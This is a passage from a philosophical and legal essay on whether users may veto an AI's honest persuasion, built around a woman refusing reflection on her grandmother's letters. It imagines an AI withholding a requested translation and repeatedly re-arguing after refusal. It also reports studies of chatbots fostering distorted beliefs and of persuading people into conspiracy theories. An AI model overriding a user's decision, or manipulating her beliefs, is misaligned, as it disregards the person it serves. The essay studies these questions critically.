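People can forfeit the right, and other considerations can outweigh it. Silver suggests that a bully may forfeit it because his current way of being violates other people's rights. He illustrates the conflict with moral demands using a case adapted from *The Terminator*, in which a man from the future tells Sarah Connor that she must have a child who will prove necessary to humanity's survival. Silver thinks there is a case that she ought to have the child, given the stakes, but he is less confident that anyone may demand it of her.

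Silver applies the same reasoning to everyday morality. If morality requires someone to change career or give away enough money to alter her standard of living, it may require her to become a different person. He thinks she then gives up a right as well as her income, and may even violate a duty of self-respect. She may have to do it anyway, but he wants people to acknowledge what she has given up. A critic could answer that people who benefit from harm to the global poor have already forfeited this right.

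Nobody else suffers if the woman reads a ready-made translation, so no moral demand outweighs her refusal. A user who bullies a colleague has a much weaker case for silencing an AI that brings up the bullying. Galley also cites Regina Rini's view that people have a duty to open themselves to others' attempts at persuasion. But Galley's dissertation is about moral persuasion, and such a duty wouldn't obviously extend to how the woman spends her evenings.

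Silver accepts that someone who has only just become autonomous may not have this right yet, because she has few self-made values to affirm. A veto based on the right might therefore leave younger teenagers unprotected, which would be a strange rule for chatbots, since many teenagers use them.

### Whether guided reflection is transformative

Silver's right protects the woman only if something she is refusing is transformative. This could be the translation work or the reflection itself.

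Forty evenings with the letters would probably teach her things she couldn't learn otherwise, such as what it is like to hear her grandmother's jokes in the original, but they probably wouldn't change her core values. If the AI claims that they would, its prediction that she would be glad becomes unreliable and Silver's right applies. If it claims only that she would enjoy the work and improve her vocabulary, the right doesn't apply, but the AI also has less reason to press her.

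Short periods of reflection rarely seem to transform people. The career-reflection trial found mostly small effects, and most of the attitude change that Hackenburg and colleagues measured wore off. Neither team looked for changes in core values, so both could have missed rare transformations. A conversation about whether to leave a religion or have a child may also differ greatly from one about career steps, since it could lead directly to a transformative choice.

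Whether autonomy arguments support a right to refuse AI-guided reflection depends partly on what counts as a transformative experience. Akhlaghi's examples of experiences that can change someone's core values include taking a university course and reading moving literature. If reading a novel qualifies, a searching conversation about one's life could too. But then a friend who keeps recommending a novel would risk violating someone's rights, which is hard to believe. Silver distinguishes new experiences from transformative ones, which helps explain why the friend does nothing wrong but makes most sessions of reflection too minor to fall under the right he describes.

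The rights that Akhlaghi and Silver describe attach to choices, so they are harder to apply to gradual change. A guardian angel that ran for years could change a person's values through thousands of small prompts, none of them transformative by itself. After switching the product on, the user might never face a single choice to accept or decline the whole change.

Somebody would also have to decide whether a session was likely to be transformative. The woman may be unable to tell beforehand, and if the AI decides, it controls whether her refusal counts. These rights can strengthen a veto over discussions of parenthood or religion, but a veto that covers any subject and requires no reason needs another basis.

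### Mental integrity

A right to mental integrity would cover more, because it protects a person's mind whatever she is choosing. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed such a right, sometimes under the name of mental self-determination, partly in response to devices that could read or alter brain activity. They often compare it with the right people have over their own bodies. Applied to the letters, the argument would be:

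1. Other people may not interfere with a person's mind without her consent.
2. Trying to change what someone believes or wants is interfering with her mind.
3. The woman has refused her consent.
4. Therefore, nobody may use an AI to keep trying to change her mind.

The main difficulty is the premise about what counts as interference. People change one another's beliefs all day without asking permission, for example by mentioning that it is raining. If all of this violated mental integrity, nobody could hold a conversation without violating someone's. One way to avoid this result is to count only influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, such as a drug or the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues call manipulation. The right then becomes plausible, but it protects the woman from an honest AI no more than a ban on manipulation would.

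An autonomy argument based on attention might apply even to honest reasoning. Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* starts from the idea that interfering with other people's agency, including their mental agency, is disrespectful unless something defeats that presumption. Marshall also describes how people maintain their beliefs partly by directing their attention and choosing which communities to spend time in. On this approach, the AI could interfere with the woman's mind even if it appealed only to her reason, because it would be taking attention she had decided to use for something else.

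Marshall thinks that fully informed, rational consent could make even underhanded rhetorical tricks permissible. If consent can justify such tricks, a person's refusal should be at least some reason not to persuade them, even by honest methods.

The argument from mental integrity is a good one against honest persuasion that the woman can't easily escape, but a weak one against honest persuasion she can easily ignore. A leaflet she can throw away hardly interferes with her, and neither does an AI whose window she can close without losing anything. An AI that won't translate until she has heard its case interferes much more, as does one that runs on top of her mail and phone. Legal freedom of thought raises a similar question about honest influence, but courts and regulators have to answer it from particular laws.

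### What is different about an AI persuader

None of these arguments depends on the persuader being a machine. Mitchell and Douglas argue that rational persuasion can be wrong in more circumstances than philosophers had recognized, and that this matters for how people assess online communication. Marin (2024) replies in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* that the environment is what makes it wrong. A private chat with a polite assistant needn't be toxic, so a special objection to AI persuasion has to be based on something about the AI.

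An AI's patience is the most obvious candidate for what sets its persuasion apart from a human's. A friend who raises a subject for the third time gives up her own time and risks a quarrel, so her persistence shows that she thinks the matter is important. An AI can ask for the thirtieth time with almost no effort, so its persistence shows very little. Yet people would also condemn a human who behaved like this. Duncan says that respect for autonomy sometimes requires even friends to stop trying to influence each other, and that incessant attempts can be disrespectful. AI makes it easier to commit a wrong that humans could already commit.

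An AI may also know a great deal about the person. In Duncan's main example, Phelipé, who has recently committed himself to putting his education first, wants to take a break from studying for a test and go to a party. His friend Alex argues that he will stay out too late again, citing earlier lapses of self-control. Duncan thinks Alex has the standing to say this but may harm Phelipé's trust in himself just when he needs to test his new commitment. An AI with access to someone's journals and calendar could do the same with far better records. For example, it could accurately list every language course the woman ever abandoned.

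Marshall describes a further danger in knowing why someone holds a belief. Some beliefs, particularly political ones, matter to people for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, and also support their reputation for thinking well. A persuader who ignores the personal reasons is insensitive. One who raises them openly is uncivil, because doing so implies that the person hasn't reasoned well. One who uses them without saying so is manipulative.

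The woman's belief that a ready-made translation would honour her grandmother well enough could be similar, if she holds it partly to avoid feeling guilty that she never learned the language properly. An AI that had inferred this would have the same three bad options. But so would a sister who knew about it, which means this objection also applies to people.

Close knowledge removes one defence that a more distant paternalist might have. *Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner 2024) argues that the distance between state and citizen makes state paternalism less objectionable, other things being equal, than paternalism between individuals. OpenAI could perhaps make a similar argument for showing every ChatGPT user the same reminder to take a break. An AI that selects its arguments from a psychological map of one woman is much closer to her than OpenAI is to those users.

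The AI also lacks a friend's relationship with the person it is trying to persuade. For Duncan, whether influence between friends is appropriate depends largely on care, vulnerability and trust. A stranger in a restaurant may recommend the clams for their taste, but if he recommends them for your cholesterol, you can fairly ask what business it is of his. A close friend may mention your cholesterol, and you might blame her if she didn't. She is glad when things go well for you and sorry when they don't, and she is open to your influence in return. An AI that persuades the woman to spend forty evenings on the letters loses nothing if she regrets it.

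Relationships other than friendship can also give someone standing. Duncan gives the example of a tutor, who can properly care about a pupil's academic performance without getting involved in the rest of the pupil's life. A user could give an AI coach a similar role, but the woman asked her AI only to translate. A human translator who withheld a translation until his client discussed her relationship with her grandmother would be overstepping in the same way.

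Each of these features would count against a human persuader too, but AI is unusual because it can combine them. A human who knows someone intimately is usually a relative or friend, and so has something to lose. People with little at stake, such as canvassers, usually know little about the person and soon move on to the next house. An AI can know someone as well as a sister does, have as little at stake as a canvasser, and never need to leave. Most people would be alarmed by a human who did all of this, and would want a way to make him stop.

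A veto also does less harm when the persuader is an AI, because friends and relatives often have their own interest in being heard. Duncan suggests that spouses may be entitled to make some demands that friends may not be, because their lives are so closely connected. If the woman told her sister never to mention the letters again, her sister could fairly answer that they came from her grandmother too, but the AI has no such stake in them.

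## Informed-choice arguments against the right

A person who refuses to hear an AI may miss facts or reflection that she needs, even if the AI loses nothing by going unheard. Critics of the right to refuse can therefore appeal to autonomy too, by arguing that people have to understand a choice before they can make it their own.

### Mill's alternative to force

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of leaving adults alone, Mill also strongly supported trying to persuade them. He argued that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, but that the person's own good does justify "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him, or entreating him". Mill even accepted pressing unrequested advice on someone, as long as that person remained the final judge. He thought people owed each other help in telling better from worse, and he complained that good manners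 kept them from pointing out one another's faults.

Mill ruled out compulsion but allowed persuasion, and allowing persuasion makes the ban on force easier to accept. A man may not lock his brother in the house to stop him drinking himself ill, but he may argue with him every Sunday. If the brother could forbid the arguments too, the man would have to choose between staying silent and using force he has no right to use. A right to refuse persuasion would therefore take away some of what Mill allowed.

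A persuasion veto takes away less than this suggests, because it binds only AI systems and the man can go on arguing. Also, Mill was writing about human advisers, who eventually tire and stop. He defended their freedom to interrupt by appealing to utility rather than abstract right, and by utility he meant people's lasting interests as beings who can improve. The value of unwanted advice therefore depends on what it does for the people who receive it.

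Two other passages in Mill support the case of the woman with her grandmother's letters. He rules out "visiting him with any evil in case he do otherwise", which would forbid the AI to withhold a translation as a penalty for refusing to reflect. He also says that people may avoid the company of those they think badly of. The woman wants to avoid the AI's company on only one subject. Mill didn't discuss that arrangement, but it is common among relatives.

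### Whether autonomy can protect ignorance

Medical ethicists have argued since at least the 1980s about whether people have a "right not to know", meaning a right to refuse information about themselves. Their usual example is Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness that eventually impairs reasoning. The child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of developing it. A genetic test can show whether they will, but some people don't want to find out.

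Critics say that autonomy can't justify this refusal, because you can't govern a life you don't understand. Rosamond Rhodes wrote that by choosing ignorance she would "leave whatever happens to chance". Harris and Keywood (2001), in *Ignorance, information and autonomy*, make the same argument about life expectancy. If a man has five years left and plans for twenty-five, many of his priorities will be wrong and some will be self-defeating. David Ost made an earlier version of the argument in 1984. As Dive summarizes it in *Rethinking the Right to Genomic Ignorance*, autonomy requires rationality and refusing information is irrational, so nobody can use autonomy to defend the refusal.

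Harris and Keywood deny that anyone has an entitlement to ignorance that overrides other people's claims, but they don't conclude that doctors should force information on everyone. Harris (2020), in *Is there a right not to know?*, adds that such a right would conflict with everyone's right to free speech and honest expression. He thinks patients have it only if doctors or their professional rules grant it. Harris's argument is a weak objection to the persuasion veto, because the woman isn't stopping the AI's developer from publishing its views, and on his own terms the developer could create the right by writing it into its rules.

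Defenders reply that someone can autonomously choose not to know. In a case from the bioethicist Roberto Andorno, Peter joins a study of mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease and declines to learn his own result. Davies and Savulescu (2021), in *The Right Not to Know*, explain how this could be coherent by separating informational decisions, about whether to receive information, from practical decisions, which use it. A woman whose father has Huntington's can learn all about the disease, know that her risk is 50%, and make a well-informed decision to skip the test. Her later decisions about children or savings will be less informed. She has used her autonomy in a way that reduces it later, as people do when they make binding promises.

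Davies and Savulescu also argue against the idea that a missing fact leaves a person with no autonomy. They compare Joe, who refuses the Huntington's test today, with Elizabeth, who lived in the late nineteenth century, before the test existed. Both lack the same fact. If Joe can't govern his life without it, neither could Elizabeth or almost anyone else in history. Counting only obtainable facts would avoid this conclusion, but it would also imply that medical progress often makes people less autonomous, since each new test adds a fact that they could have and don't. It is more plausible that autonomy comes in degrees and that Joe can have enough of it without the test. A duty to have as much autonomy as possible would oblige people to put seeking information ahead of everything else they value.

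But these replies don't support a right without limits. Mill's best-known example is a traveller about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill says you may hold him back to make sure he knows the danger, because he doesn't want to fall into the river, but you must let him cross once he knows. Davies and Savulescu think holding him back is justified because he would agree to it, since he would surely rather have someone seize his arm than drown. It is harder to assume that a patient would agree to hear a diagnosis. She may badly want children and know that a diagnosis would stop her from having them. Telling her is also less urgent than stopping the traveller, because medical news can nearly always wait a day.

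Davies and Savulescu still require the patient to know what she is refusing to hear about. If a doctor tells her that something has come up in her test results and she refuses to hear any more, they don't think she has made even a minimally informed decision.

### A genetics rule and its reversal

American geneticists had to make policy on this disputed question. Sequencing a patient's genome to explain one illness can also reveal signs of others, known as incidental findings. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), a professional body, recommended that laboratories always look for certain incidental findings and report them. ACMG's clarification that year, *Incidental Findings in Clinical Genomics*, describes a list of 57 genes and 24 disorders for which early treatment is likely to prevent serious illness or death. It confirms that patients could not opt out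 of the laboratory's report to their clinician.

The college thought the duty to warn patients outweighed concerns about their autonomy. It also thought asking patients first would be impractical, because an informed refusal would require counselling about many conditions unrelated to the reason for the test. A patient who didn't want the findings could avoid them only by declining sequencing.

The policy lasted about a year. ACMG (2014) announced that spring that patients should be able to opt out, though its board still considered the findings important and potentially of great value to families. *In Reversal, Genetics Group Says Patients Should Be Allowed to Refuse 'Incidental' Findings* (Couzin-Frankel, 2014) reported that the college was apparently giving in to pressure from its members. In a survey ACMG published later that year, most of the members surveyed wanted clinicians to consider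 patients' preferences and let them refuse.

The reversal shows that a profession can change what patients must give up in order to refuse. Under the 2013 rule, patients who wanted to avoid the findings had to forgo the test, much as the woman would have to close the window and lose her translator. After 2014 they could have the test and refuse the findings. The reversal doesn't refute Harris and Keywood, because a majority of geneticists can be wrong about autonomy.

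ACMG also moved the opt-out conversation to when the clinician sends off the sample, before anyone has a result. This avoids a problem that Davies and Savulescu sum up as "the asking does the telling". If a stranger asks whether you would like to know if the bridge ahead is safe, you can guess that it isn't. Similarly, a doctor who asks whether a patient wants to hear about one particular disease suggests that there is something to tell. But if every patient gets the same question before the test, none of them can infer anything from being asked.

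### Refusing when there is no new fact

AI-guided reflection often supplies no new facts. The woman knows whose letters these are, how badly she reads the language, and that the AI thinks she should translate them herself. If she refuses to discuss it further, she can describe what she is refusing, so she easily meets Davies and Savulescu's requirement. The AI may also have facts to offer, such as that the work would take forty evenings, but she can ask for those without agreeing to explore her feelings about them.

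A critic can restate the objection in terms of self-knowledge. The woman might learn through reflection what she cares about, and she can hardly run her own life without knowing that. The best support for this comes from Bortolotti (2012), who defends people who refuse genetic tests. In *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, she argues that genetic facts help people carry out their plans but aren't necessary for self-authorship, which she describes as setting goals that fit one's own beliefs, desires and values. Francis, who doesn't want to know whether he has the Huntington's gene, can still set such goals. But Bortolotti thinks self-authorship does require knowledge of one's own attitudes.

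Bortolotti gives the example of Gina, who plans to have children. In one version of the case, Gina learns that she is infertile and starts saving for treatment. The news makes her plan more likely to succeed, but the plan was already hers. In another version, Gina plans to become a mother because her community expects it. If she examined her own values, she would find that she has no strong desire for children and is happy with her career and marriage. In this version, her ignorance of her own mind undermines her claim to have chosen motherhood. Bortolotti's argument therefore gives people a defence for refusing a genetic test, but not for refusing to think about what they want.

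This is a serious problem for the veto, but Gina lost track of her own wishes because people around her kept asking why she didn't want children. An AI that keeps asking the woman why she doesn't want to do the translation is doing the same thing, and it could leave her with a plan that isn't hers.

The woman is also refusing only one source of help in knowing herself. Bortolotti says people learn about their attitudes from a good friend or even a stranger's casual comment, and those sources remain open to her. The right not to know is similarly narrow in Davies and Savulescu's account. Jane may have this right against her doctor, but her father doesn't violate it by telling her about his own Huntington's diagnosis.

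The quality of the self-knowledge also matters. Bortolotti describes participants in psychology experiments who discovered that they would hurt a stranger when told to, or that they rated overweight job applicants lower. These findings were unpleasant but useful, and they were based on what the participants had done. An AI's theory about why the woman wants a ready-made translation is usually a guess. If she accepts a wrong guess, she will know herself less well than before.

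### Refusals that hardship has shaped

People with few options often learn to want less. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compared them to the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences. Suppose the woman's teachers laughed at her accent and her father thought languages were wasted on girls. She now says she has no interest in reading the letters herself. A critic of the veto could say that if the AI accepted this answer, it would be deferring to her father.

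The objection is particularly troubling when someone refuses to reflect, because reflection is one way she might notice what happened to her. People who are dominated can learn not to ask questions, and a right to refuse could then protect that habit even though someone else forced it on them.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, also worries about disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted guides and suffer more from a bad choice, but is mainly concerned with how AI affects people's aspirations. A system that ranks careers or predicts success can make one future look realistic and lead its user to overlook others, while she believes she is choosing freely. This is a philosophical argument without new data, but it shows that the case for overriding the woman's refusal overlooks the influence an AI would itself have on her while trying to free her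 from her father's.

The larger problem is that discounting such refusals has no natural limit. Everyone's wants have a history, and most histories include some poverty, prejudice or overbearing relatives. An AI with access to a person's journals could find grounds to overrule almost anyone, and most easily those whom others have overruled all their lives. It could then treat a person's refusal to discuss the matter as further evidence, which restarts the deliberation loop.

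Shortly after declaring each person sovereign over his own body and mind, Mill excluded what he called "backward states of society" and accepted despotism over "barbarians" if it improved them. He reasoned that liberty suits only people who can already improve through free discussion. His exception is a warning here because anyone who wanted to rule could claim that his subjects weren't ready for liberty.

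Elsewhere Mill answers this well. He says that when outsiders overrule someone about her own life, they rely on "general presumptions" that may be false, and that they may well misapply even when true. Strict fathers may often put their daughters off learning, but the AI can't infer from that why this woman wants a translation.

A narrower version of the objection would cover only ongoing domination, such as a husband who reads over his wife's shoulder while she types. Ongoing domination is easier to define than a damaging childhood, but it raises the separate question of whether the refusal is really hers. For past deprivation, offering more options is a better remedy than arguing more. If the AI mentions once that the local library runs a free class in her grandmother's language, the woman with the damaging childhood gains a choice she can use without discussing her father.

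### What people would miss

A veto would deprive some people of a chance to correct a false belief. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and even people with deeply entrenched beliefs changed their minds somewhat. The effect was undiminished two months later, whereas most of the political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured wore off.

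Someone who begins at 80 on a 100-point scale and drops by 20% ends at 64, so she still leans towards the theory. The participants had also agreed to a conversation. Someone who has just told an AI to drop the subject might respond much less, or might hold the belief more firmly. The study therefore shows what willing people gain, and a right to refuse takes nothing from them because they can still choose to have the conversation.

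In later experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-4o could argue people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them, which limits this benefit. Someone who refuses all such conversations may miss a correction but may also avoid being deceived.

People may also refuse because they expect the truth to hurt more than it would. Bortolotti reports research on people who were tested for their risk of breast cancer or Huntington's disease. Those with bad results were more distressed than those with good ones, but their distress usually stayed within the normal range and was worst just after the news. Some found knowing easier than uncertainty. These findings are a reason to tell hesitant people how others have coped. They are weaker evidence about people who firmly refuse, since those who choose to be tested may be the ones best able to bear the result.

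A critic could add that people are poor judges of which conversations are good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude for ones that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't authentically hers, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. They call this "disempowerment potential", because a transcript seldom shows what the person believed or did afterwards.

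The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, although rates were higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude called someone the user knew "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some users later regretted sending Claude's drafts, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

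Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. They say this may reveal a conflict between what people like at the time and what serves them in the long run, but it could also reflect a lasting wish to defer.

It is reasonable to fear that people who like this kind of conversation will veto an AI that challenges them and keep one that flatters them. The ratings don't show whether they would, because the researchers weren't studying people who had refused persuasion. In many of the worrying conversations, users wanted the AI to make a judgment for them, which the veto wouldn't oblige it to do. If a man believes his neighbours are spying on him and tells the AI to stop arguing about it, the AI has to stop, but it can still decline to confirm the story.

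The same ratings are a problem for defenders of AI-guided reflection. If people approve of conversations that weaken their judgment, a user's thanks after a reflection session don't show that the session helped her. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves, and warn that an AI risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, "however well-intentioned".

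### One disclosure, then silence

An obvious compromise is to let the AI tell the person once, clearly, what it thinks she is missing, then drop the subject unless she returns to it. This is roughly how Mill treats the traveller at the bridge. Davies and Savulescu reach a related minimum from two opposed views of autonomy, as doing what one prefers and as a duty to govern oneself. On either view, they think a patient should at least know what the information concerns and that she can choose whether to receive it.

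The compromise works well for a fact that the person couldn't have known and that can be reported in a sentence, such as a letter's mention of a house the family may still own. Hearing it disturbs her very little.

It fits reflection less well, because the AI is estimating what she would value, not reporting a rotten plank that it has seen and she hasn't. It can disclose only its opinion, and might do so without the argument by saying, "I think you'd be glad later to have done this yourself, and I can explain why if you ask." Anything longer starts to become the conversation she may not want.

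Even a brief offer can go too far. If the AI asks whether she would like to discuss why she avoids her grandmother's language, she has begun thinking about it before she can refuse. The geneticists' change of timing suggests that the AI could ask every user at the outset, before it has formed any view of them, whether they want remarks of this kind. A yes-or-no choice might leave people unsure what they were refusing, so the AI could list the subjects it might raise, such as money, health, family and habits, just as Davies and Savulescu allow doctors to offer patients a generic list of conditions.

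A rule of mentioning each subject once also needs a limit on the number of subjects. An assistant that raised fifty things about the woman's life, once each, would follow the rule and still exasperate her.

Some people will want a veto that excludes even the single disclosure. Davies and Savulescu consider a similar rule for patients. The argument for it is based on domination, which means being subject to someone's arbitrary power even if that person never uses it. When doctors decide which refusals count, some will misjudge and some will ignore what the patient wants. An absolute veto would take that decision away from doctors. Davies and Savulescu think the argument deserves an answer but reject it as too cautious, because the veto would make it much harder for patients to plan their lives and could prevent doctors from asking the questions that their basic work requires.

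Their answer is weaker for reflection. A doctor can hardly treat a patient without discussing her symptoms, but an AI can translate letters without discussing what their reader would value after more thought. An absolute veto on guided reflection would therefore barely harm the service and would leave the AI no discretion to abuse. Their answer is much stronger for facts. An assistant that could never volunteer an unwelcome fact couldn't tell the woman that the last page of a letter was missing.

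## What current law and AI developers' rules protect

If the woman complained to a regulator that a truthful AI wouldn't stop arguing with her about the letters, the regulator probably wouldn't act, because the laws closest to her problem mostly deal with deception, coercion and advertising. AI developers' own rules cover more of what she wants, but she can't enforce them.

### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

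Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of AI influence since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only when all four of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
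3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The woman's AI does not meet the second condition because it is open and truthful. The Commission says the ban does not cover "lawful persuasion", and it describes persuasion as transparent about its aims, accurate, and supportive of a person's ability to judge for herself.

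She could make two arguments in reply. First, the Commission also writes that people in persuasive interactions know about the attempt to influence them and "can freely and autonomously choose it", and she has chosen to refuse it. Second, it reads the Act as covering some techniques that people notice but can't resist, which might describe an AI that wears someone down over twenty rounds. But she would still have to meet the fourth condition, which requires significant harm. Forty evenings of translation hardly qualifies, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

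The harm condition leaves some subliminal techniques outside the ban. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses such techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and away from smoking. The Commission considers that the ban doesn't cover this, because the users' discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. The Act therefore offers little protection against an AI that influences people for their own good, even covertly.

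The ban also gives the woman no power of her own, such as a veto that would end the conversation. It places duties on the companies that provide or deploy AI systems, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can start an investigation by complaining to a national authority. The authority can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It doesn't have to show that anybody intended the manipulation, since an AI can pick up manipulative techniques in training.

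The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 to ban AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes a consultation in which most of the member states present saw no need to amend the list of bans. They had little experience to draw on because the rules for enforcing the bans applied only from August 2026.

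### EU rules on unwanted marketing

Older EU laws come closer to giving people a veto. Under Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can object at any time, without giving a reason, to a company using their personal data for direct marketing, including related profiling. The company must then stop using the data for that purpose, whether its advertisements are truthful or misleading.

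The same article gives weaker protection when data is used for other purposes. If a company relies on its "legitimate interests" to process the woman's data, she has to object on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling reasons. If her AI used her data on that basis to estimate her idealized preferences, she would have to explain herself to make it stop, which is what she hoped to avoid.

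The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans persistent and unwanted sales approaches by telephone, email or other remote media. It also bans salespeople from ignoring a consumer's request to leave their home. An AI that kept pushing a paid language course might break the first rule, but the woman's AI probably doesn't, because it isn't selling anything.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, comes closest to addressing the deliberation loop. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their ability to choose freely. The European Commission may issue guidelines on how the article applies to specific practices, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made. But the law defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content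 to the public, which a private conversation with an assistant doesn't do.

### Freedom of thought and the right to try to convince

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights give everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Under certain conditions, governments may restrict how people act on their beliefs, but they may not restrict what people think. Because this protection of thought is absolute, it has to be fairly narrow, or ordinary argument would violate it.

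In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought includes freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. He discussed consent, concealment, unequal power and harm as factors for telling permissible influence from impermissible. The woman could point to her lack of consent and perhaps to unequal power, but her AI conceals nothing and the harm is slight. Shaheed's factors are proposals, not binding law, and like the moral case for mental integrity, they don't settle when honest talk becomes interference.

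The European Court of Human Rights considered honest persuasion in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). Minos Kokkinakis was a Jehovah's Witness whom Greek police had arrested more than 60 times. In 1986 he and his wife visited a woman in Crete, Mrs Kyriakaki, at home and discussed religion with her. Her husband, a cantor at the local Orthodox church, told the police. Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis of proselytism, a crime that included trying to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements, fraud, or taking advantage of their inexperience, trust, need or naivety.

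The European Court of Human Rights found, by six votes to three, that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion. The judges reasoned that this freedom includes, in principle, the right to try to convince one's neighbour, because without that right the freedom to change one's religion would probably have no practical effect. They held that the Convention protects bearing Christian witness but not improper proselytism. Drawing on a 1956 report from the World Council of Churches, they described improper proselytism as offering material or social advantages to win converts, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, or even using violence or brainwashing. The Greek courts had mostly repeated the wording of the law without showing how Kokkinakis had acted improperly.

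The judgment concerns methods, so it helps the woman only if her AI uses a bad one. Offering the translation as a reward for a session of reflection would be something like buying converts, while merely arguing would be closer to bearing witness. The judges also didn't rule on what Mrs Kyriakaki could demand of a visitor she wanted to leave. The case concerned whether the state could punish him, and Article 9 protected him as a believer. An AI has no religion to practise, although the company behind it could appeal to freedom of expression.

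A later case is more useful to someone who can't easily walk away. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), three Pentecostal air force officers had tried to convert airmen under their command as well as civilians. The Court accepted their convictions for approaching the airmen but not those for approaching civilians. It reasoned that military rank can make it hard for a subordinate to rebuff a superior or leave a conversation the superior started. The woman at home can close the window, so her position is more like a civilian's. An employee whose firm makes her use an AI coach, even a polite one, may be closer to the airmen.

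### A householder's power to stop the mail

In the 1960s, annual complaints to the U.S. Postmaster General about unsolicited sexual advertisements in the mail rose from 50,000 to 250,000. Congress responded in 1967 with a law that let householders require the senders to stop mailing them. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), rejecting mail-order businesses' claim that it violated their constitutional right to communicate. The law remains in force as 39 U.S.C. § 3008.

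The procedure starts when someone receives an advertisement that she considers "erotically arousing or sexually provocative". She notifies the postal authorities, who must order the sender to stop writing to her and to take her name off its mailing lists. She alone decides whether the advertisement is provocative, and the Court remarked that she could use the law even against a dry goods catalogue.

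Congress had first considered letting the Postmaster General judge the advertisements, but the House removed that step to keep the government out of decisions about content. A lower court then read the law as stopping only advertisements similar to the first one, but the Supreme Court held that an order stops all further mail from the sender. Otherwise the householder would have to keep inspecting her mail, and an official would have to compare new advertisements with old ones, which would look like censorship.

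The Court also held that she can't be made to decide "on repeated occasions" whether the sender has changed its material enough to be acceptable. An AI that keeps rewording its case for translating the letters puts the woman in that position.

The sender gets a hearing if the authorities believe it has disobeyed. It can dispute whether the first item was an advertisement and whether it sent anything afterwards, but not the householder's judgment or good faith. The hearing is therefore limited to facts that are easy to check.

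*Rowan* is the closest legal model for a persuasion veto because the recipient decides and need not justify her decision. She can refuse even honest persuasion. The main objection from informed choice is that this power would keep out ideas and arguments that the householder should ideally receive and consider. The Court accepted that it would, but answered that "no one has a right to press even 'good' ideas on an unwilling recipient".

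The model has limits. The Court upheld a power that Congress had created, and didn't hold that householders would have it without the law. The law covers only senders of advertisements. The justices relied heavily on the privacy of the home, and accepted that people are often a captive audience elsewhere. The woman may be at home when she talks to her AI, but she chose to use it.

A larger difference is that an order under this law ends all mail from the sender. Applied literally to an AI assistant, it would end the woman's translation help along with the arguments, and she can already do that by closing the window. She wants to stop the AI on one subject and keep using it for others. Somebody would then have to decide whether a remark about her grandmother's dialect is a translator's note or another argument, which is the question of similarity that the Court was glad to avoid.

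Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Douglas, raised a separate worry. Householders could extend an order to their children under 19 who lived with them, so parents might cut off an 18-year-old from political or religious material. Brennan thought this could be unconstitutional and understood the Court to have left the question open. A parent who controlled a family's AI account could cause the same problem by using a veto on behalf of a teenager who wanted to hear the arguments.

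### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents apply to ordinary conversations, including honest ones, and on some points they protect the woman more than the law does.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell the model not to pursue an agenda of its own, and make its default goal to help the user, not to convince her of anything. If a conversation seems to be heading toward a conflict with the user's long-term goals, the model should note this briefly and respectfully. Once she understands the concern, it should respect her decision. This is close to the compromise of one disclosure followed by silence.

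Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, including choices Claude wouldn't make. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. The constitution also lists lecturing or moralizing when nobody asked as a fault of over-cautious assistants.

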